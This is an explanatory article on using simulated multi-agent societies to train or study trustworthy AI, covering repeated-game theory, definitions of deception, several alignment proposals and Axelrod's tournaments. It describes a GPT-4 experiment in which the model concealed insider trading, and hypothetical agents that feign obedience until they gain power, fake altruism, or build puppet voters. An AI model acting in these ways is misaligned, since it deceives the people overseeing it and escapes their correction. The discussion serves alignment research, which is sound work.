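# Training and studying trustworthy AI in simulated societies where deception is possible

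## Why honesty can pay among agents able to lie

A simulated society is a computer program in which several artificial agents act, exchange messages and receive payoffs over many rounds. Some researchers propose to train AI systems in such societies by leaving the agents free to lie to one another, setting the payoffs so that liars lose over time, and observing what the agents become. Others run similar simulations only to learn when agents cooperate and when they deceive. Both kinds of work draw on a theory that mathematicians and economists have developed since the 1950s to explain why selfish players would keep their word to each other.

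### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act so. The standard two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950; the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two suspects in separate cells, each with an offer of freedom for informing on the other. Each player picks one of two moves, cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs most often used, a player earns:

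| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Defecting earns a player 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Defection is better either way, so a player doesn't need to predict the other's move or even know the other's payoffs. Both players defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

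Talking beforehand does not help in a single round. Both players can promise to cooperate, but the promise does not change any of the four payoffs, so communication mostly gives them a chance to lie.

### When betrayal costs more than it earns

Repetition changes players' incentives because they can respond in later rounds to each other's earlier moves. But the game must have no known end. If both players know that round 100 is the last, nothing they do in it can have later consequences, so both defect. Their moves in round 99 then cannot influence round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually assume that after every round there is some probability δ of another. At δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. δ can also be a discount factor, the weight of the next round relative to the current one, and the Stanford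 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics hardly differs.

Suppose two agents have been cooperating and one of them considers breaking its word. Betrayal earns T instead of R, a gain of 5 − 3 = 2 in the current round. With probability q the partner notices, and from then on it defects for good. The betrayer can do no better than defect in return, so it earns P instead of R, a loss of 3 − 1 = 2, in every later round. The loss in the next round counts at weight δ, the one after at δ², and so on, which sums to δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

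δq(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

At δ = 0.9, a betrayer risks losing a future worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18. Honesty is at least as good as betrayal if q × 18 is at least 2, so q must be at least 0.11. This threshold is low, since an agent that gets away with betrayal eight times in nine only breaks even. The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to betray in every round until someone notices.

Now let one round offer an unusual prize, with every other round left as before. If betrayal earns 20 in that round, the gain is 17, and q must be at least 17/18, or 0.94. If it earns 22, the gain is 19. The whole future is worth only 18, so no rate of detection suffices. The lowest q at which honesty pays depends heavily on how long a future the agents have:

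| δ | Future at risk | Temptation 5 | Single temptation of 20 | Single temptation of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | none suffices | none suffices |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.94 | none suffices |
| 0.99 | 198 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The designer of a simulated society sets all of these numbers. Longer relationships, better detection and larger gains from cooperation favour honesty, while large one-off rewards for lying discourage it. In the plain repeated game, each player sees the other's moves, so q is 1 and honesty is worthwhile whenever δ is at least 0.5. q is lower when an agent can hide what it did, for instance by blaming a missing delivery on the weather.

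### What the condition takes for granted

The calculation assumes that punishment is permanent. It uses a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and never cooperates again. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, call repetition perhaps the best-known way to get cooperation in such games. Their example is two grim-trigger players, neither of whom gains by deviating from the strategy if δ is high enough.

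Milder punishment deters betrayal less. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, scored highest in the computer tournaments that made it famous, though later entrants beat it. An agent that betrays a tit-for-tat player once and then makes amends earns 0 instead of 3 for one round. At δ = 0.9, that is a loss of 2.7 rather than 18. To deter betrayal for the ordinary temptation of 5, q must be at least 0.74, and any single temptation above 5.7 is worth taking even if the partner always notices.

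A perfect public record does not guarantee punishment either. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) models a seller who meets a new buyer in every period, promises good quality, and is tempted to skimp once the buyer has agreed to purchase. Every buyer sees the outcomes of all past sales. But each buys only once and cares only about his own purchase, so he trusts the seller as long as good quality is likely enough, and has no reason to hold out for better. If he gains as much from a good purchase as he loses from a bad one, a 50% chance of good quality is enough. In that case, in the equilibria that are best for a patient seller, one whose costs lie between the highest and lowest possible ends up cheating half the time, the most that buyers will tolerate.

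The condition also assumes no false alarms. If one honest round in twenty triggers punishment by mistake, cooperation will eventually break down whatever anyone does, so a betrayer has less to lose, about 12.4 instead of 18. The betrayer is also deterred only by how much betrayal raises the chance of punishment. For both reasons, q has to rise from 0.11 to 0.21.

In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study how players might use statistics to detect cheating. Their players agree to vary their moves at random in fixed proportions but see only the resulting moves, so a cheat can pass for an unlucky honest player. Each player cooperates as long as a running test finds the record consistent with the agreement, and punishes permanently once the evidence of cheating is strong enough. One version of the test limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, even in an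 endless game, but it handles only cheats who deviate in the same way every round. Another checks the record in blocks and deters any pattern of cheating, but it doesn't limit the chance of false punishment over the whole game. The researchers note that auditors and anti-doping agencies work similarly, since they can rarely be certain of a single violation and act when a long record becomes too improbable.

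Agents may not be honest even when honesty pays. Grim trigger is stable once both agents play it, but so is permanent defection. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that repeated games have a vast range of stable outcomes, from full cooperation to almost none, but does not determine which one the players will reach. Conitzer and Oesterheld also warn that cooperation can be brittle. They describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so that third parties punish it as well. As conditions in that model changed gradually, the group able to sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to no one.

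### Defection, deception, betrayal and trustworthiness

Several terms in this field sound similar but mean different things. Suppose two fishing crews share a lake. Each gains by overfishing, but both are ruined if both do it.

Cooperation is the move that leaves both sides better off if both make it, such as a crew keeping to its quota. Defection is the selfish move, whether or not it involves deception. A crew that announces it will take double its share, then does so in full view, has defected without deceiving anyone.

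Deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief in order to gain by it. A crew deceives its rivals if it marks an empty bay as full of fish on the shared map and so keeps them away from the good water. It could do the same without saying anything false, by anchoring in the empty bay for a morning. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, whereas deception depends on what the audience comes to believe. Deception can therefore occur without a lie, as in the anchoring example, and a lie that everyone sees through is not deception.

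An agent betrays another by defecting after the other has relied on its promise or past cooperation. For example, two fishing crews agree to rest a lake for a month, and one goes out at night while the other leaves its nets ashore because of the agreement. An agent is trustworthy if it keeps faith with those who rely on it, even when betraying them would benefit it and go unnoticed. A trustworthy crew stays ashore even in a month when its neighbours are away and nobody could count the fish.

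The phrase "in order to gain" in the definition of deception implies intent, and it is far from clear that a simple robot or a language model intends anything. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a functional definition that does not require intent, borrowed from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's and acts reasonably on it, and if that action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition includes a program's bluffs but excludes a chatbot's ordinary factual errors, because the chatbot gains nothing from them.

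Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that deceptive-looking behaviour proves less than it seems to. He imagines a device that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit to it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, but the prospect of misleading someone plays no part in causing the concealment. He proposes checking whether a system denies trades it made, where denial protects its profits, more often than it confesses to trades it never made. If it does, the advantage of misleading others is probably part of the cause.

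For judging harm, the functional definition is enough. A claim about what an agent has become needs something closer to Shkolnikov's comparison.

### Cooperation that lasts as long as it pays

Suppose two agents play the repeated game at δ = 0.9, with a detection probability somewhat above 0.11. One is trustworthy. The other checks the inequality before every move and cooperates whenever honesty has the higher expected payoff. Their records are still identical after a thousand rounds. If betrayal then earns 22 in a later round, only the trustworthy agent keeps its word.

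Economists have described this second agent for decades. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Reliable behaviour earns credibility, which explains how long-term arrangements survive without binding contracts, but in some situations the credible agent then benefits from exploiting its reputation. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a long-lived player who announces what it intends to do and then acts, facing a series of partners who each play only briefly. The player may be an honest type, whose action always matches the announcement, or an opportunist free to do anything. The opportunist can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for honesty, provided the partners are unsure which actions are open to it at the time.

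An agent's good record is weak evidence of trustworthiness if the agent never had a chance to gain by betrayal. People disagree about whether it would be good enough for an AI system to cooperate only out of self-interest. Such cooperation is real while it lasts, and the partner receives the same payoffs as it would from a sincere cooperator.

### How a simulation produces behaviour

Researchers have two main ways of developing agents' behaviour in a simulation. One is selection over generations. The program starts with a population of agents that follow different strategies, often random ones, and has them play. It copies the high scorers into the next generation, usually with small random changes, and drops the low scorers. After many generations, the population consists of descendants of the agents that scored well, even though no individual agent has to learn anything.

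The other is reinforcement learning, which changes an agent through its own experience. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *Cooperative Agents*, from a Cooperative AI Foundation course, describes the simplest case, in which the opponent never changes. The designer lets the agent play a hundred or a thousand times with different policies (rules for choosing actions) and keeps the one with the best payoff. The result is a best reply to that opponent. If the opponent is also learning, the agent's moves affect what the opponent does later, which makes the problem much harder.

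Selection and reinforcement learning both act only on the score. Among partners that cooperate whatever happens, the best-scoring policy is to defect every time, so a society without punishers will breed or train cheats. A calculating agent scores the same as a trustworthy one until it has a chance to betray someone profitably, and then it scores higher. A designer who wants trustworthy agents therefore has to keep such chances out of the simulation or shape the agents with something besides the payoffs.

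Language models complicate this account because they already have habits learned from human text and earlier training. A researcher can place them in a simulated society without changing them.

In training, the simulation changes the agents and the designer hopes to use them elsewhere, so it matters whether their behaviour carries over to the new setting. In study, the researcher wants to learn when agents cooperate or deceive, and may discard them afterwards. A study can therefore be a good experiment even if its simulated world is full of successful liars, which would count as a failure in training.

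Studies in which language models play assigned roles have their own weakness, because they directly measure only how a given model acts in a given role. Shkolnikov discusses an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, played an investment manager under pressure to perform. It received an insider tip, traded on it and then concealed the reason from its fictional manager, although no one had told it to lie. How often it made the trade depended strongly on the instructions, which ranged from urging profit to forbidding such conduct. Shkolnikov attributes the concealment to the character, since the experimenters supplied the role and the goal, and does not think it establishes that the model has a deceptive aim of its own. He grants that the behaviour can still do harm.

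## Proposals to train AI in a simulated society

People who propose to train trustworthy AI in a simulated society disagree about what kind of agent the training should produce. Some want agents that repay good treatment, others want obedient or altruistic agents, and a start-up in San Francisco wants agents that adopt the goals of their group. The start-up runs simulated worlds, while the other proposals exist only as essays and forum posts.

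### A society where someone smarter may always turn up

The proposal closest to the theory of repeated games comes from ozb, a pseudonymous author on the internet forum LessWrong. It aims to recreate the pressures that, in ozb's view, gave humans their morals. *Half-baked alignment idea* gives the first version, and *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, a follow-up about AI as an ally, adds most of the detail.

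The society contains agents of very different intelligence, and new ones keep arriving. Even the smartest agent can expect to meet a much smarter one eventually, which will treat it according to how it treated weaker agents. ozb hopes that agents will respect weaker ones because they want stronger ones to respect them. Intelligence alone must not guarantee success, so several weak agents can join forces against a strong one, and even strong agents need partners.

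Food gives agents a reason to cooperate. Basic food is plentiful, and disease, not hunger, limits the population. The best food takes joint effort, as big game does for human hunters. In the simplest version, an agent eats only if enough others vote for it. A more complex version could require tokens, which every agent receives at a fixed rate. Agents can send each other messages, so they can make promises and lie. No outside judge grades their cooperation, since an agent could learn to deceive the judge. Instead, an agent does well if others are willing to work with it. The expected result is that agents play a form of tit-for-tat that leans towards cooperation, and that they detect and deter liars.

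All this pushes in the direction in which honesty pays: cheating gains little, good partners are valuable, and a smarter agent may find out.

After reading the first comments, ozb gave humans a special status in the simulated society. Some agents are "copyable", which means they can return after death with their memories and perhaps a better brain, so a murdered agent can come back more intelligent and still resent its killer. "Non-copyable" agents represent humans. They die permanently, but they can have children and pass their resentments on to them. Whenever a non-copyable agent dies, every agent in the society loses points. ozb reasons that AIs might fairly regard humans as belligerent, since humans kill AIs, and that the penalty gives AIs a reason to protect humans anyway.

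Each agent has two parts. The "brain" is a language model like ChatGPT. The "conscience" is a smaller network trained by reinforcement learning inside the society. It receives the agent's perceptions, queries the brain in ordinary language and chooses the agent's actions. Training pairs consciences with brains of varying ability, so that a conscience learns to direct a brain more capable than itself. After training, the conscience stays fixed while the brain can keep learning.

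ozb offered this arrangement to a commenter who had argued that an agent able to update its beliefs would soon notice that it could do well without cooperating with humans. Freezing the conscience does fix the agent's goals. But the conscience relies on the brain to interpret events, and a brain that describes a betrayal as self-defence could still get the conscience to approve it.

### Liars, puppets and easy victims

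In this society an agent eats if others believe that it cooperates. A commenter objected that this rewards seeming cooperative, and that an agent with a new method of deception would benefit until the others learned to detect it. Training might then produce agents that are skilled at lying and very suspicious of each other. ozb accepted that there would be an arms race, as there is among humans, but expected that agents able to escape it and cooperate sincerely would do even better. When the commenter asked how they would escape, ozb replied that genuine altruism is computationally hard to fake, so evolution favours some genuine altruism, particularly where cooperation is very beneficial and there is little to fight over.

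This reply depends on whether the effort of faking outweighs the gains. A sincere agent simply cooperates, while a faker has to examine every encounter for a safe chance to cheat, which takes mental effort k per encounter. If safe chances make up a fraction f of encounters and each is worth g, faking is worthwhile when f × g exceeds k. With g = 2 and one safe chance in a hundred encounters, an agent gains by faking if k is less than 0.02. Plentiful food keeps g low, as the design intends. But the cleverest agents, whose sincerity matters most, think with the least effort and find the most safe chances. A small conscience might be too simple to scheme by itself, but it can use the brain's reasoning to do so.

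A commenter on the follow-up also objected that agents stay good at catching rogues only if there are rogues to catch, because training erodes any skill that is no longer useful enough to maintain. In the long run, the society would then have a stable number of rogues, some of whom benefit from going rogue, much as human societies have a stable amount of crime.

Suppose that checking a partner uses 1 unit of an agent's food and that exposing a cheat saves it 20. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one partner in twenty is a cheat. If cheats become rarer than that, agents stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again and cheats multiply, so their share hovers around 5%. Harsher punishment does not lower this share, because agents respond by checking less. If a cheat gains 2 units when unchecked and loses 18 when caught, checking one encounter in ten is enough to make cheating unprofitable.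 If the loss rises to 38, checking one in twenty is enough, so agents check half as often. To reduce the share of cheats, the designer would have to reduce the food that checking uses or make exposing a cheat more valuable to the agent that does it.

ozb agreed that the society would probably settle in this way, and claimed only that the result could be better in expectation than any other plausible outcome. That is a much weaker claim than that the society would produce trustworthy agents. A developer who picks one agent from it to put to work might pick a successful rogue.

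The voting system also has a weakness. A clever agent could build a swarm of puppets, simple AIs that always support it, and use their votes to remove its opponents. ozb called this a legitimate point and compared it to a politician who favours immigration to win the immigrants' votes. The author tentatively answered that agents might not try this, because it is not a valid strategy in the simulation. But agents that can't build puppets during training don't learn that doing so is wrong. If they could build them, issuing tokens at a fixed rate per agent would directly reward it, since an agent with fifty puppets would control fifty extra incomes.

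Another participant in the thread wanted to give votes only to humans, and to keep logs of the agents' thoughts so that others could settle disputes. The critic replied that the training world contains no humans, and that if anyone could reliably read an agent's thoughts, it would be simpler to train the agent directly to have good thoughts. The participant answered that nobody can reliably tell good thoughts from bad in every situation. That is a reasonable defence of using a society at all, because the agents judge one another by their actions. It is less helpful against puppets, which would vote as their maker wished no matter what the maker did.

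A commenter asked whether the designer would punish an agent that plays tit-for-tat with its equals but defects against agents too dim to notice the cheating. The design relies on a smarter agent arriving later and holding the cheat to account. That agent would have to learn what happened, which the victims cannot tell it, and would need a reason to care how they were treated, which the food supply does not obviously provide. Another commenter suggested making the agents roughly equal in power, so that a few very clever ones could not take control unnoticed. ozb preferred to keep the wide range and add enough agents that each would have a few peers near its own level. These peers could detect more of the cheating, but they too would need a reason to punish it on a stranger's behalf.

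Tit-for-tat also retaliates after mistakes. The same critic imagined an AI that sees one person pat another on the back, mistakes this for an attack and feels justified in responding. However clever the AI became, it would sometimes wrongly judge a human to be a liar or an aggressor. The critic would prefer an AI that never hurts humans, even if it thinks they deserve it.

The penalty for the death of a non-copyable agent partly addresses this concern, but its effect depends on how large it is. Suppose there are 100 agents, and one of them can gain 10 points by killing a non-copyable agent for its food. If every agent loses 4 points for the death, the killer still gains 6 points overall, while the other 99 lose 396 in total. The penalty has then created a new social dilemma, in which the other agents must police such killings. If every agent loses more than 10 points, no agent gains by killing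 for food.

A commenter who made this argument without the numbers added that a large enough penalty for harming humans would make most of the other rules unnecessary, if anyone could define harm well enough. ozb's penalty covers only killing and leaves lesser harms to the general habit of cooperation. The commenter asked how that habit would stop an agent from hurting someone it did not need as a partner, and nothing in the design ensures that it would.

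### Training for obedience

Three years before ChatGPT-style models came to dominate discussions of this topic, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described a problem that any simulated society used to train AI would face.

Ngo predicted in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) that agents trained together would develop their most interesting abilities more in response to one another than to the official reward. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might invent new ways to communicate or form coalitions. They might also acquire lasting motives, such as a desire to hoard resources, because hoarding helped in almost every situation.

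If developers then gave such an agent a little extra training to run a company, it could give up hoarding, or it could work out that it would end up with more by feigning obedience until it had power. Ngo thought feigned obedience more likely because it takes only one further inference, whereas giving up hoarding means unlearning a goal that training has reinforced for a very long time.

His remedy was to put commands from humans, or from characters representing them, into the virtual world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The commands should often conflict with what the agents already want, and may even be ones that people would never give in real life, so that the agents learn to follow instructions regardless of their content.

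Ngo later described a training scheme with a planner and a worker. The planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated to do alone. The worker gets the same reward but never sees the instructions, so it has to rely on the planner's short commands. The task changes midway, which teaches the worker to keep listening, and each worker is paired with many planners so that it does not adapt to one planner's habits. Any private goal the worker develops should then reduce its reward in some of the tasks. He included these ideas in *Shaping safer goals*, a sequence of posts whose proposals he called "speculative brainstorming".

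One commenter on *Multi-agent safety* warned that training might select agents that obey because they know disobedience will get them killed, and that such agents would have no reason to obey outside the simulation. The commenter also pointed out that if everyone obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can deceive the others by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Agents would then learn to distrust any command that did not match the exact format they were used to.

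Another commenter used Ngo's company example to argue that an agent that already wants to survive and gather resources could learn that following instructions serves those ends, without coming to value obedience. Ngo shared the concern but hoped that timing would help. His commands would begin perhaps 20% of the way through training, before other motives had become fixed, while the training to run a company would come in the last 1%. He also pointed out that the commands could be chosen to oppose whatever the agents wanted at first. An agent that only pretended to value obedience would then have to give up more of what it wanted during training, but it would still follow even an order that badly conflicted with its goals if it expected a large enough penalty for refusing.

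### Sealed worlds and a final choice

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes both training and testing AI in simulated societies. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", where empowerment is roughly an agent's ability to bring about whatever it may want. A simbox is a sealed simulation whose inhabitants grow up, learn, cooperate and compete to survive without knowing they are in a simulation. Cannell wants researchers to try many AI designs in small simulated societies, keep the designs that produce altruists, and gradually move on to agents with human-level intelligence.

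Panels of human judges watch the agents in situations where one agent's choice strongly affects others, and score how well the choice serves the others' wishes. Narrow AI programs learn to predict these scores so that the method can cover more cases. The judges can inspect an agent's memories and inner monologue as well as its actions. The scores never enter the simulation, so agents cannot use them to learn how to please the judges.

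This removes the most direct incentive to deceive the judges, but some selection for appearances remains because researchers use the scores to decide which designs to develop further. A design that happens to produce agents that look kinder than they are will also survive, even if none of those agents intended to mislead a judge. The safeguard against this is inspecting the agents' thoughts, which works only to the extent that the inspection is accurate.

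For Cannell, the central difficulty is balancing an agent's selfish drive against altruism as it develops. A young agent needs some selfish drive to gain skills and power before it can do much for others. Its test scores will therefore fluctuate, and he notes that altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. Researchers would need to test each design many times, at different ages and levels of ability.

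The last test comes when one agent has won. It can give up its own life to resurrect all the others and give them lasting power, or it can leave them dead and keep permanent power over the world. Nobody could punish a betrayal afterwards, so if the agent believes the choice is real, the test can reveal its trustworthiness in a way that a long record of good conduct cannot.

Cannell suggests a further check, in which the losers leave the simulation and choose which winner's world they want to live in. He compares it to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from economics that assesses each participant by the effect of its choices on everyone else.

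The plan would be expensive. Cannell estimates that early human-level AI will need 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics processors. A cluster of 1,000 could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if they shared most of their memories and skills. He warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind. It would also weaken the test, since agents that get along with near-copies of themselves may not get along with strangers.

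A reader pointed out to ozb that the proposal was similar to Cannell's. ozb agreed that they overlapped, but thought the newer one was more concrete about where morals come from, namely rewards designed with game theory to favour cooperation and tit-for-tat. This difference affects what each proposal could establish, because Cannell's human judges can prefer an altruist to an agent that reciprocates out of self-interest, whereas the food and votes in ozb's society reward both alike.

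### Softmax and organic alignment

Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded Softmax. Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* described it as a ten-person start-up, part research lab and part aspiring business. Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was interim chief executive of OpenAI. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, he argued that AI systems should develop genuine care for their local communities, and that controlling them with rigid rules is the wrong approach.

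Softmax calls its alternative organic alignment. *Align to flourish* defines this as what happens when individuals who depend on one another take on the shared goal of the group's healthy development. Its main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different work but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism alive. Softmax says families, teams and nations form in a similar way.

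Softmax contrasts organic alignment with "hierarchical" alignment, in which a person or a set of rules controls the AI. It argues that hierarchical alignment fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and that this is more likely to happen when the AI is smarter. If so, control would work best on weak systems, where people need it least. In organic alignment, a smarter agent is supposed to be better at aligning itself. But an agent that is better able to align with a group is not necessarily more inclined to, and the same understanding of other agents would also help it deceive them.

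Bodies can also fail from within, as in cancer, when a line of cells multiplies at the expense of the organism that feeds it. A group of AI agents could fail in the same way if one member took the benefits of membership and copied itself without contributing. The other members would have to catch every such defector early, because missing one could be enough to cause this failure. The definition is also a problem because it rests on mutual dependence. If a group of AIs could meet all its own needs, it would have no obvious reason to count humans as members and might see them as a drain on its resources.

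Softmax planned to start with multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds. Each agent has to find its role while the others are still finding theirs, so what works keeps changing. The first goal was for agents to learn to align with each other in small groups. Groups that succeeded would then act as larger agents and learn to align with other groups, and so on until they were large enough to form the same kind of relationship with humans.

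A more recent argument for this kind of training comes from a poll that spread on social media. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If most people press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Anyone who presses red is therefore safe, but in a group of 100, 49 people die if 49 press blue, and nobody dies if 51 do. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay published by Softmax, Agarwal (2026) reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and more often chose red when they reasoned at length. He does not treat this as conclusive, since small changes in wording alter the answers.

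Agarwal suspects that models pick up cooperative habits from human text, and that training on mathematics and code teaches them to look for the best individual move instead. He proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", in which models would practise bargaining, forming coalitions and repairing trust in worlds where their actions have consequences. Training would reward agents that reason well about other agents and find forms of cooperation that last despite incentives to break them.

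Agarwal draws a comparison with programming, where models improved greatly once they could train on problems with checkable answers. Cooperation has no test as clear as whether a program passes or fails, and the essay does not give a formula for the reward. A score based on how long cooperation lasted would also reward agents that were waiting for a better moment to defect. Agarwal acknowledges that training agents among other agents may lead to an arms race in which they get better at defecting and hiding their motives. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because a world of many interacting AIs may be coming whatever researchers prefer.

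Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes the online leagues the company now runs for multiplayer games. People work with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to build players and enter them in ranked matches. Between matches, they can study replays and improve their players' instructions or memory, or train a model of their own. They can also publish new games, which the company calls "coworlds", with graders that score play.

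Softmax says that skills such as cooperation and negotiation carry over from these games to the real world. Its mission statement and league page give no measurements of this transfer, or of whether agents become more honest or more loyal to their groups. In October 2026, its *Essays and research* page listed two new essays by Bloomin and Shear, one on where trust in AI systems comes from and one surveying the main approaches to alignment.

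### Which agents would do well

Each proposal has an intended winner, but a different sort of agent could often score just as well:

| Proposal | What it rewards | Intended result | What might also succeed | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ozb | Other agents' willingness to share food and votes | Agents that return good treatment, even to the weak | Cheats that pick victims unable to notice | Forum posts |
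| Ngo | Following instructions | Agents that value obedience | Agents that obey only to avoid the penalty | Forum posts |
| Cannell | High scores from hidden human judges | Altruists | Designs whose agents look kinder than they are | An essay |
| Softmax | Success in multiplayer games | Agents that share their group's goals | Strong players that cooperate only when it helps them win | Public game leagues |

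Softmax's leagues show that people can build and run social worlds for AI agents, though this was already fairly clear. The behaviour the leagues select for depends on the games. A ranked league rewards winning, so it favours loyalty to a group only where the rules make loyalty a good way to win.

Of the other proposals, the forum would be the easiest to try, since a small version needs only simple agents, food and a way to exchange messages. A researcher could also add Cannell's final choice, in which each agent gets one chance after training to take everything from a weaker partner, with no witnesses and no later rounds. If most agents took it, they would have learned from the society when cheating was safe. If most refused, that would be some evidence for ozb's claim that real altruism is easier than a good imitation, although agents that had never met a safe chance to cheat might refuse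 out of habit.

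## Axelrod's tournaments and what later beat tit-for-tat

Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran what became the best-known simulated contest between selfish agents. The agents were short computer programs that other people had written to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The programs could not send messages, and each saw every move its partner made, so there was little room for lying. They could still betray a partner that had come to rely on them, and some programmers designed their entries to do so.

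### Two victories for the simplest program

Axelrod recruited mainly game theory experts for the first tournament and published the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). His book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes both tournaments in detail. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and RANDOM, a program that cooperated at random half the time. A game lasted 200 moves with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Axelrod ran the round robin five times. Two programs would score 600 points each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they never did. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points per game.

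Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent head to head. It defects only after its partner has defected, so whenever it scores 5 points by defecting against a cooperating partner, that partner has already done the same to it. It therefore ends each game either level or exactly 5 points behind.

Tit-for-tat's game against JOSS shows how little such a lead can be worth. JOSS copied its partner's last move, except that it defected 10% of the time after the partner had cooperated. It first did so on move 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated on move 7, JOSS retaliated for that on move 8, and the two kept taking turns defecting. JOSS's second unprovoked defection, on move 25, led to mutual defection for the rest of the game. JOSS won by 241 to 236, but both programs scored less than half of what they would have with steady cooperation.

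Axelrod ranked the programs by total points, not games won, so earning a lot alongside a partner mattered more than outscoring it. He called eight of the entries "nice" because they never defected first, except perhaps in the last couple of moves. They took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs earned about 600 points with one another. The lowest-scoring nice program was a version of grim trigger, which never forgave a defection.

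Axelrod found at least three programs that would have beaten tit-for-tat even in this field. One was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. He had mailed it to prospective contestants as a sample entry, but nobody submitted it. Another was a more optimistic version of DOWNING, an entry that estimated how its partner responded to its moves and chose accordingly. DOWNING began by assuming that its partners were unresponsive, so it defected on the first two moves and provoked retaliation. If it had begun by assuming that they were responsive, it would have won by a large margin instead of coming tenth.

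For his second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), Axelrod received 62 entries from people who had read his analysis of the first. The entrants included professors and a ten-year-old computer hobbyist. This time the players did not know how long a game would last. Under the rules, each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair.

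By the second tournament, some entrants had learned to write forgiving programs, while others had learned to exploit them. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit-for-two-tats, which would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. One reason was TESTER, a program that defected on its first move to test its partner's response. If the partner retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it soon began defecting on every other move, which tit-for-two-tats never punished.

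TRANQUILIZER was closer to a confidence trickster, usually cooperating for one or two dozen moves before it tried an unprovoked defection. If its partner put up with that, it defected more often, up to a quarter of the time. But TRANQUILIZER came only 27th and TESTER 46th, because they lost what they gained from lenient partners when they played against those that retaliated. Tit-for-tat, which retaliated at once and forgave at once, won again.

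Axelrod then simulated what would happen if programs became more or less common according to their scores. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those died out, HARRINGTON's score fell, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct too. Tit-for-tat was then the most common program and was still growing faster than any other.

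Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from these results: don't try to earn more than your partner, don't defect first, return both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever.

### How much of the victory was luck

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) got the surviving code of the original entries running on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. The results varied because some programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won 31%, so it might have won the original tournament with different random numbers. It played much like tit-for-tat but could break out of cycles of retaliation, and it checked every 25 moves whether its partner seemed random or hostile.

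Tit-for-tat also benefited from the other programs in the tournament. Many entrants knew that it had won before and wrote programs that cooperated well with it. On average, the programs in the rerun cooperated on 75% of moves. Knight and colleagues tried adding each possible combination of up to four later strategies from a pool of 209, and tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the resulting tournaments, depending on how many strategies they added. When they added all 209 at once, it did not finish in the top 16.

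Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reached a similar view in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* by re-analysing data from the first tournament. They found that tit-for-tat's success depended on how Axelrod designed the tournament, how he measured success and which payoffs he chose.

### Evolving a strategy instead of writing one

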